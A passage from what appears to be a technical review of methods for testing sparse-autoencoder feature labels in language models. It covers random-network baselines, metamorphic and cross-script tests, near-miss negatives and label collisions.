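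They also found the effect in linear combinations of neurons, which are weighted sums of the neurons' values. This matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features are also built from weighted sums. Training an SAE may well produce better directions than picking a neuron does, but a list of top examples isn't evidence that it has. Modern pipelines sample broad web text, which probably makes the illusion milder than a narrow collection of questions would. A label could still fail on legal contracts, chat logs or source code if the sample contained little such text.

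### Good scores on networks that learned nothing

Testing a label on a second collection of texts can show that it fits only the first, but not whether the network learned the concept in the label, because a network with random weights can also produce features that are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* with Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

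| Version | What Heap and colleagues did to the network |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left it unchanged |
| Step 0 | Used the weights it had before any training |
| Randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred |

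They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score the labels. Their main measure was the highlight-scoring task that Paulo and colleagues call fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For two of the models, the team also trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and got similar results.

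The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. In the three random versions, the word "papers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Random layers scramble that list the same way each time, so an SAE can still learn to detect it. In the noise control, "papers" has no consistent form, and the labels are useless even though the weights are trained.

Heap and colleagues make the argument more exact with a toy model. Suppose the input $x$ is a mixture of a few active concepts $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds one direction per concept and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

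$$x' = Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This is again a mixture of the same few concepts, with new directions $WD$. An SAE that could recover the concepts from $x$ may also be able to recover them from $x'$, even though $W$ is untrained. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and small experiments suggested that random nonlinear steps may even make their inputs look sparser. The team does not determine which effect matters more.

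The overlap between trained and randomized models doesn't hold for every network. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Earlier work at Anthropic also found that label scores differed between trained and random weights in a one-layer model. In a study of chess models, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because individual words are both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The overlap does hold for the larger language models they studied, which are closer to the ones people want to explain.

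The features also differed in a way that the scores missed. For each feature, the team calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers deal with more abstract concepts. In randomized networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Entropy doesn't directly measure abstractness, since a feature that responds to unrelated words would also have high entropy, but it is easy to compute and shows a difference that the average label score doesn't show.

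### Some of the random labels were also false

Some labels in the published samples of features fail as ordinary descriptions. One feature in a randomized network was active on "small", but its label covered size adjectives in general and nouns for things whose size is mentioned. One of its top three examples mentions separate areas for large and small dogs, and only "small" counts as active there. This example contradicts the label, which predicts that the feature would also be active on "large".

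Another feature, from an untrained network, had a label beginning "Nouns denoting people who train others", but its top examples included Asics trainers, which are shoes. A third feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. In each case the explainer model described a concept when the examples had a word in common.

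A search over inputs could refute all three labels without any knowledge of how the network got its weights. A tester could replace "small" with "large", look for "trainers" in other senses, or try words for authority other than "Stark". Part of the apparent problem with random networks is therefore the familiar one of labels that are too broad. If researchers scored labels on such near misses, average scores might fall further for random networks than for trained ones, because more of the random networks' features respond to single tokens. This is a guess, but researchers could check it with Heap and colleagues' set-up.

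### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Researchers can also randomize parts of the SAE instead of the network under study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but restricted what the SAE could learn in three baselines. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values. The second fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each feature is active. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move during training but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

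GPT-4o mini described 200 features per SAE. To score each description, it then used it to judge 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that didn't. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. With random encoder directions, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. The label scores come from a single run, but the team repeated the other measurements with three random seeds. In those repeats, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at predicting a concept from a single feature in 21 of 30, and at editing one fact while leaving others alone in 20 of 30.

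There is also a question about how random the soft-frozen SAE really is. Its constraint allows a decoder direction of the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so $d$ can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range, but a direction doesn't have to match exactly to be useful. The encoder was also free to learn in this version, and a label predicts the encoder's output. The near-tie at 0.88 and 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that labels describe random features well.

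The random encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels, and the drop there was large. Still, the remaining 30% show that some random directions in a trained model's activations get a respectable label score. Bolukbasi and colleagues found much the same for combinations of BERT neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They mixed 3,200 directions into activations with 100 dimensions, made some directions much more common than others, and gave each SAE the correct number of features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the components that make them up. A label can still describe one of its features accurately,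 but that doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own building blocks.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as a statistical problem with a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. Some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

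A correction for multiple tests was enough to deal with the salmon. It often isn't enough for neural networks, because a random network really does carry information about its input. A finding can be far above chance and still be no better than what the same method finds in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing each finding with an explicit alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. If $T$ is the score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random ones, the p-value is

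$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from 100 randomly reinitialized versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. Chance was the wrong comparison in both tasks because the words alone reveal a good deal about sentiment and grammar.

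Randomizing the whole model tests only whether training mattered at all. Testing whether the later layers add anything requires keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing just those layers. In Pythia 160M, the embeddings of place names alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end. A claim that the model "learns geography" in its later layers should rest on the difference between trained and random layers, not on the full score.

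### Claims that no input can refute

A label for a feature in a random network may be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something to its inputs, such as preserving their sparse structure, and an SAE may capture that faithfully. If a feature in an untrained network is active only on the word "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a true label, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to detect the word.

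A longer search or a different corpus cannot expose this kind of overclaim, because the label correctly predicts the feature's activation on every text. Refuting the claim that training created the feature requires comparing the trained network with a control network.

Such a control is harder to apply to a single label than to a probe, because feature 500 in one SAE has no counterpart in another. One solution would be to search each control network for the feature that best fits the label. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to choose the trained network's feature by the same search. Suppose that "the word 'papers'" has an F1 score of 0.90 in the trained network, and that the best feature in 12 of 20 random networks scores at least as high. The p-value is then 13/21, or 0.62, so the score gives no reason to think that training mattered. A label about legal obligations, tested in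 several languages, would be much better evidence of learning if it scored only 0.70 but no feature in the random networks scored above 0.30.

The main obstacle is computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE, so 20 controls would take ten days. The multiple-testing problem from the salmon study also applies. If someone tests 1,000 labels at the 5% level and training made no difference to any of them, about 50 will pass anyway, and 20 controls are too few to correct for that. It may be more practical to run a few controls per model and use them to learn which kinds of label random networks can also support. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that random networks will often support labels for single words, but will less often support accurate labels for features spread over many different words.

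A feature that fails this comparison may still be important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise notes that the layers that failed to beat the random networks on parts of speech still contain grammatical information, much of it inherited from the embeddings. A trained model may depend heavily on a "papers" feature that random weights would also have provided. Testing whether it does requires changing the feature and observing the output. These experiments can mislead too. In the subspace patching illusion, for example, an edit works by activating an alternative pathway.

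## Metamorphic testing: changing an input in ways the label says should or should not matter

Metamorphic testing is a way to produce counterexamples like "coffin" on purpose. A tester takes a text that activates a feature, changes one thing about it, and checks whether the feature responds as it should if the label is correct.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it reports a length of 34 from c to a. This is hard to confirm in a large network, but if the network has no one-way links, the shortest route from a to c must have the same length. If the program reports a different length from a to c, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the tester has found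 a fault without knowing the right length.

They also wanted testers to make more use of the tests a program had passed. For example, a program might search the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly report that 25 is in sixth place. But its code skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper part of the list, so it wrongly reports that the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40 are missing. A feature's top-activating examples are like the search for 25 because the label usually fits them, and small changes to those examples are a good place to look for errors.

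Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication. If the inputs stand in a relation $R_i$, the outputs should stand in a relation $R_o$:

$$R_i(x, x') \Rightarrow R_o(f(x), f(x'))$$

Here $x$ is the source input, $x'$ is the follow-up input made from it, and $f$ is the program. To test a feature, replace $f$ with the feature's value $a$. One relation might then be:

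$$x' \text{ is a paraphrase of } x \ \Rightarrow\ \big(a(x) > 0 \text{ if and only if } a(x') > 0\big)$$

A stricter version would also limit the size of the change, $a(x') - a(x)$. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) stresses that metamorphic testing is efficient because a tester can define a relation once and apply it to any number of inputs.

A metamorphic relation only requires judging whether an edit could change how well a text fits the feature's label, which is easier than judging whether the text fits. Two people may disagree about whether a sentence is about deception, but they will probably agree that a good translation of it is about deception to the same degree.

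A violation doesn't show which of the two texts is the counterexample. Suppose a feature is active on a sentence and inactive on its paraphrase. If both texts fit the label, the paraphrase is a missed firing. If neither fits, the original sentence is an unexpected firing. The label is wrong in both cases but needs a different correction in each.

### Relations for one label

Suppose a feature has the label "diseases" and is active on the sentence "The reporter wrote a long article about measles." A rival label, "words that begin with 'mea'", fits that sentence equally well. The table shows what each label predicts after changes to the sentence.

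| Change | New text | "diseases" | "words that begin with 'mea'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Measles was the subject of the journalist's lengthy piece." | active | active |
| Synonym | "The reporter wrote a long article about rubeola." | active | inactive |
| Translation into Serbian | "Novinar je napisao dug članak o malim boginjama." | active | inactive |
| Change of script | "Новинар је написао дуг чланак о малим богињама." | active | inactive |
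| New concept, similar spelling | "The reporter wrote a long article about measurement." | inactive | active |
| New concept, different spelling | "The reporter wrote a long article about gardening." | inactive | inactive |

The paraphrase and the sentence about gardening can't distinguish between the two labels, because both labels predict the same result for each. A tester who used only these two kinds of change could run thousands of tests without noticing that the feature responds to spelling. The synonym and "measurement" are better tests because the labels predict different results for them.

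No relation is right for every feature. A feature for diseases should stay active after the change to "rubeola", but a spelling feature should not. Even for labels about meaning, the right relation depends on the exact claim. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should not change a program's verdict of "positive". Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a graded sentiment score. By the same reasoning, changing "good" to "excellent" should leave a feature for positive opinions active, but it could correctly activate a feature for strong praise.

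Adding an irrelevant sentence is another change that shouldn't affect a feature labeled "diseases". Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured $a(x') - a(x)$ at the same word before and after each change. They used 27 SAEs trained on eight language models. In all 27, irrelevant context and changes of format shifted the features more than small edits to words or punctuation did. Mei and Ma selected the features that reacted most strongly and most consistently, so the result describes only those, and some of them may properly track format or context. Still, a tester who makes only small edits would miss the larger shifts.

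### One language in two scripts

Translating or paraphrasing a text can change its meaning slightly. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple program can convert one into the other without losing information. The language, words, word order and meaning all stay the same, so nobody has to judge whether the edit preserved the concept. Both versions are also natural text, unlike most romanized text, such as Hindi in Latin letters, which a model may seldom have seen in training.

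Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, built a test on this property. It uses 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, split about evenly among news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

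The model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. A feature was tested on a sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These differ in language, script and wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to something in the content. Karne then looked up the feature's label on Neuronpedia and had a language model discard labels about spelling, grammar or a particular language, which removed a third of the labels.

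A label such as "diseases and conditions" mentions no language, so it predicts that the feature will also be active on every other version of the sentence. The miss rate measures how often this fails:

$$\text{MR}_\ell(c) = \frac{1}{|P_\ell|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P_\ell} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i(s_c) = 0\big]$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the set of selected pairs of a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$ at layer $\ell$, and $s_c$ is version $c$ of the sentence. The bracket is 1 if the feature is inactive on $s_c$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of pairs in which the feature failed to activate.

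| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed the two Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the miss rates for the two scripts did not clearly differ. The features responded to content to some extent, since they were inactive on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences.

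The features may work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. English makes up 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web archive, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. Smaller models fit this pattern too. In the last layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, features missed 54% of the Serbian versions and 6% of the English paraphrases. But Karne had no direct measure of how much of each language or script was in the models' training data.

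### What the Serbian misses mean

The fourfold gap is an upper bound because of how the pairs were chosen. Every feature had already been active on the English original, and an English paraphrase shares many details with it. A feature that responded to one of those details, and not to the concept in the label, would often respond to the paraphrase too. The Russian original has the same advantage, but neither Serbian version does. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, so 1.35 is a more reliable figure than four.

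Changing the script also changes the tokenization. The model's tokenizer splits the Cyrillic sentences into about 14% more pieces than the Latin ones. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions shared, but that check covered all active features, not the labelled features' misses specifically. Whatever the cause, a label that mentions neither tokens nor scripts implies no difference between the two versions.

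Karne's choice to read each feature only at the last token of the sentence matters more. A feature could be active on the Serbian word for "measles" but inactive by the full stop, and this would count as a miss. Taking the highest value anywhere in the sentence would test the labels more fairly, though it might also pick up more accidental activations.

Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of these cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the feature had missed. In the other 42%, the feature had fired unexpectedly in English and Russian on a sentence that didn't contain the concept, and the Serbian version only made this noticeable. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

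The miss rate therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to the same content, and it overstates the number of missed firings. Some missed firings are real, however. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about infectious diseases, but not on the Serbian Latin one. Someone using a "deception" or "violence" feature to monitor a model would want to know about such gaps, which cannot be inferred from the label. A label written from mostly English examples should be marked as applying to English unless someone has tested it in other languages.

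### Similar texts and paraphrases

The sensitivity score of Tian and colleagues also relies on a metamorphic relation, namely that a text closely resembling a feature's examples should activate the feature too. They instructed a model to write imitations that keep whatever the examples have in common and vary only what differs among them. The score is the fraction of these imitations that activate the feature.

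The relation depends on how good the imitations are, and human judges rated most of the failed ones indistinguishable from real examples. The imitations also weren't copies, since they shared long runs of words with the real examples slightly less often than the real examples did with each other. But in about 30% of the imitations, the word that should have activated the feature had at most five tokens before it, and these failed more often. Eight features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability but had zero sensitivity, and this flaw may explain three of them.

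Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after the team adjusted for how often the features were active. More specific features may be easier to name, but they seem to activate less reliably on inputs that match their names.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases to find out why a feature might become inactive. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature but allow only the $k$ highest-scoring ones to be active. A feature can drop out under paraphrase because other features now score higher, even if its own score barely changed. When the text was reworded, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

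Raising $k$ made this worse for rare features. Their average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, because the larger $k$ put the cutoff in a crowded part of the ranking, where tiny shifts change the order. The width of the SAE made little difference. Tian and colleagues instead found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. The two teams used different models, types of SAE and rewrites, so it isn't clear which result generalizes.

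If a feature was barely above the cutoff on the source text, its failure to activate on a paraphrase is weak evidence against its label. The evidence is stronger if the feature was far above the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues add that some rare features may track particular words or grammar, in which case a paraphrase should deactivate them. Even if a feature stays active on many paraphrases, it may not stay active on the next one. Guaranteeing that it will would require a proven bound on how much rewording can change its value.

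### Removing the concept

A label also implies that the feature will stop activating when the concept is removed. This is harder to test because the edit has to remove the concept without changing the rest of the text. Replacing "measles" with "measurement" removes the disease by changing one word, but removing a style of writing means changing more of the text.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such an edit can fall well short. The study had Google's Gemini rewrite texts to remove whatever a feature's label described. For a label about complex sentences with punctuation or conjunctions in the middle, the rewrites reduced the feature's activation by only 20% on average across 384 documents, while the other active features changed by 30%. For a label about value judgments and evaluative adjectives, the figures were 20% and 16%.

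When a feature stays active after a rewrite, the activations alone can't show whether the label named the wrong property or Gemini left much of the right one in place. A tester would need to check the rewritten texts, perhaps by asking people who haven't seen the activations whether the concept is still there. Until then, the result is only a possible unexpected firing.

The opposite edit, inserting a typical word into unrelated text, avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves the original text intact. It works best for features that may respond to single tokens.

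### How many alarms are false

Nobody has measured how often metamorphic tests of feature labels raise false alarms across many kinds of edit. The closest large set of results comes from tests of language models' outputs. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and the Mixtral-based Hermes 2, in 561,267 tests. The tasks included answering questions, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

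On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, though the rate for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. The team inspected more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. One relation allowed misspellings that shouldn't change the meaning, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

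Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. Two correct answers can be worded differently, and the comparison program sometimes counted the difference as a failure. Models can also give different answers to the same question. When the team repeated the failed tests, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

Tests of features should avoid most of these other problems. A feature's value is a number, so nobody has to compare the meanings of two answers, and it should be nearly the same each time the model reads the same text. Bad edits are still a risk, so it is better to use transliteration or single-word swaps where they suit the label, and to have people check a sample of violations where they don't.

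The study also shows that a model can pass a test even when its original answer is wrong. The datasets included correct answers, so the team could identify these cases. In about 27% of all tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. Checking the relation therefore missed roughly three quarters of the wrong original answers, because the models made the same mistake twice. Similarly, a feature that responds to "coff" would pass if every paraphrase kept the word "coffee". In 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so checking that answer alone would have missed the violation.

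### Choosing what to change

Edits that leave the important words alone have little chance of exposing a fault. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, therefore decided what to change using attribution methods, which score each word by how much it contributed to a prediction. They tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news articles and software reports. Editing the words with the highest scores, or adding distracting ones, produced 2.3 times as many verified failures as conventional edits.

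To count as verified, an edit had to pass two automatic checks. First, another model judged whether the original and the edited text implied each other. Checking both directions matters because "The clinic treats measles" implies "The clinic treats diseases", even though the second sentence has lost information. Second, edits that made the text much less fluent were rejected. Human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted edits had kept the right category.

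Such filters still need to be checked. Chen and Besenk illustrate their method with the change from "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The two-way check gave this change a score of 0.65 out of 1, although most readers would say the meaning had changed. A test that treated these sentences as equivalent could wrongly count a feature's response to the difference as a failure.

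A feature's activations show which word to edit. A tester can replace the word on which the feature is most active with a synonym, then with a word that looks similar, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If the feature stays active on the synonym but not on the lookalike, this supports a label that describes the word's meaning rather than its spelling.

### Testing attribution scores

Researchers can also use metamorphic testing to check attribution scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* tests SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, on models that predict house prices and wine quality from tables of numbers. The researchers trained 85 models for each task and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. They then changed one input variable at a time and checked whether the predictions moved as the scores implied.

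| What the scores imply | Violations, house prices | Violations, wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked variable moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% with both methods | 26% with SHAP, 20% with LIME |
| If one variable scores twice as high as another, changing it has about twice the effect | 51% with SHAP, 33% with LIME | 70% with SHAP, 69% with LIME |
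| If two models have different top variables, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% with SHAP, 72% with LIME | 66% with SHAP, too few cases with LIME |

The scores were better at ranking variables than at measuring their influence. A reader could usually rely on them to find the most important variable, at least for house prices, but would often be wrong to conclude from them that one variable mattered twice as much as another.

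The last row is similar to the problem with the five coffee features in Llama, whose labels implied differences that the features mostly didn't have. Here, the scores implied that two models relied on different variables, but the models' behaviour usually didn't confirm this. Testing only one of the models could not have shown that.

A fourth relation concerned variables with scores near zero. Between 26% and 33% of them still affected the prediction or the explanation when changed. For randomly assigned scores the figure was 100%, so the methods' scores did carry some information. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* also warns that a violation doesn't always mean the attribution method failed, since a variable may matter only in combination with others. Changing two variables together could test for this, which changing one at a time can't.

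## Near misses found in text and counterexamples written by language models

Besides editing texts that already activate a feature, researchers can look for counterexamples in existing text or ask a language model to write new ones.

### Near misses in existing text

Random texts that don't activate a feature rarely show that its label is too broad, so researchers also score labels on hard negatives. If a feature is active only on red wine but is labeled "wine", a text about white wine is a hard negative.

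In a scoring pipeline, "negative" only means that the feature is inactive on the text. A hard negative may therefore still fit the label, as the white wine does, in which case it is a missed firing. No hard negative can be an unexpected firing, because the feature is inactive on all of them.

One way to find near misses is to search for sentences similar to those that activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that negative examples chosen this way refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods.

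Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the autoencoder's decoder directions to find near misses, because features with similar directions often respond to related things. For each feature, they collected up to 50 texts that didn't activate it but did activate a feature with a similar direction. They added up to 50 random texts that didn't activate the feature and up to 50 texts that activated it. One language model wrote the feature's label from separate articles, and another used the label to judge how likely each text was to activate the feature.

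Their score, AUROC, is the chance that the judge ranks an active text above an inactive one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the averages for 100 randomly chosen features in each model. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels.

| Model | Random inactive texts | Texts that activate a similar feature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
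| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Every model's score fell, and the labels lost between 30% and 47% of their advantage over guessing. Gemma 2 9B had the best score on random texts but did no better than GPT-2 on the near misses.

The choice of negatives can also affect which method looks better. Delisle and Tan propose removing one dominant direction from a model's activations before training an SAE. For the 100 most important features of Qwen 2.5 7B, with labels by the Mistral model, this raised the score on random texts from 0.586 to 0.699, but the score on near misses barely changed, from 0.625 to 0.621. With labels by the Qwen model, the score on near misses still rose, from 0.509 to 0.629. Before the direction was removed, the Mistral model's labels scored higher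 on near misses than on random texts, so a similar decoder direction doesn't guarantee a harder test.

A score on near misses doesn't estimate how often a label is wrong on ordinary text, where near misses are rare. Some failures may come from feature absorption, which is at least partly a flaw in the feature rather than in its label.

### Labels that fit several features

A label can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, although according to the researchers' notes, some of these features were active in algebra, some in scientific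 text or code, and some in several languages.

To measure how much a label leaves open, McCann calculates the remaining uncertainty about which feature it refers to:

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that share label $a$. The result was 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The 82.1% probably overstates how often labels repeat across a whole SAE. The most common labels in the collection all concern singular and plural words, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma features come from one conceptual area. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more, but hasn't tested this. Counting identical labels might understate repetition among machine-written ones, since "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural" would count as different.

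"Plural nouns" may well be a true description of all 101 features, so it is a mistake to write about "the plural-noun feature" as if there were only one. A detection score can't reveal this mistake, because it is based on comparing each label only with its own feature.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that brings in the neighbours. The tester picks the $k$ features most often active on the same texts as feature $f$. For each neighbour $g$, the tester draws a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. A judge $J$ reads only the label of $f$ and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature:

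$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

If $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ fires on plural nouns in cookery, the label "plural nouns" scores about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. Any $t^-$ that fits the label is also an ordinary missed firing, so the test searches where a broad label is most likely to have counterexamples.

McCann hasn't run the test, but Delisle and Tan's near misses are much like $t^-$, and the lower scores on them suggest that many labels would do poorly. McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems less useful. "Plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score even if the other 100 features were all in other layers, and trivially rewording the label would restore the score.

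Sometimes no label can separate two features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a concept between them without any discernible rule. For example, one might respond to an arbitrary half of the words about mathematics and the other to the rest. Each looks like a clean mathematics feature on its own, so testing features one at a time doesn't expose the split.

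DECODE is a visual tool that helps researchers tell such failures apart. They first compare the activating examples of similar features side by side to see whether the features split a concept arbitrarily. If not, they check whether the labels fit the examples. A label may not fit because it misses the context or a pattern in spelling or word form, or because the examples have nothing in common. Researchers can rewrite a label that missed something, but they have to retrain the SAE to fix an incoherent split.

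The tool also shows labels from three explainer models and three kinds of score, and uses agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Agreement among explainers is weak evidence if they all read the same examples, since three models that saw only texts about coffee would probably all miss "coffin". Kim and colleagues include the scores because they recognize that explainers may share biases. After researchers classify a small set of features by hand, a classifier extends their decisions to the rest, which numbered 16,384 in the case study.

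### The case for reasoning features

Good near misses are hard to retrieve for an abstract label such as "reasoning", because few texts sound like reasoning but contain none. A language model can write such texts instead.

Several teams have identified SAE features that are more active when a model works through a problem step by step than when it answers directly. Strengthening some of these features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence, so the evidence linking them to reasoning goes beyond their top examples. But step-by-step text has its own vocabulary, such as "wait", "let me" and "therefore". A feature that responded only to "wait" would show the same difference in activation. Strengthening it would make the model write "wait" more often, which could by itself lead to longer answers.

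*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* sets three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not activate just because a text contains phrases common in reasoning. And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The team began by selecting candidates that met the first condition. It took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general web texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest value in each text. It then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

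$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on web text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

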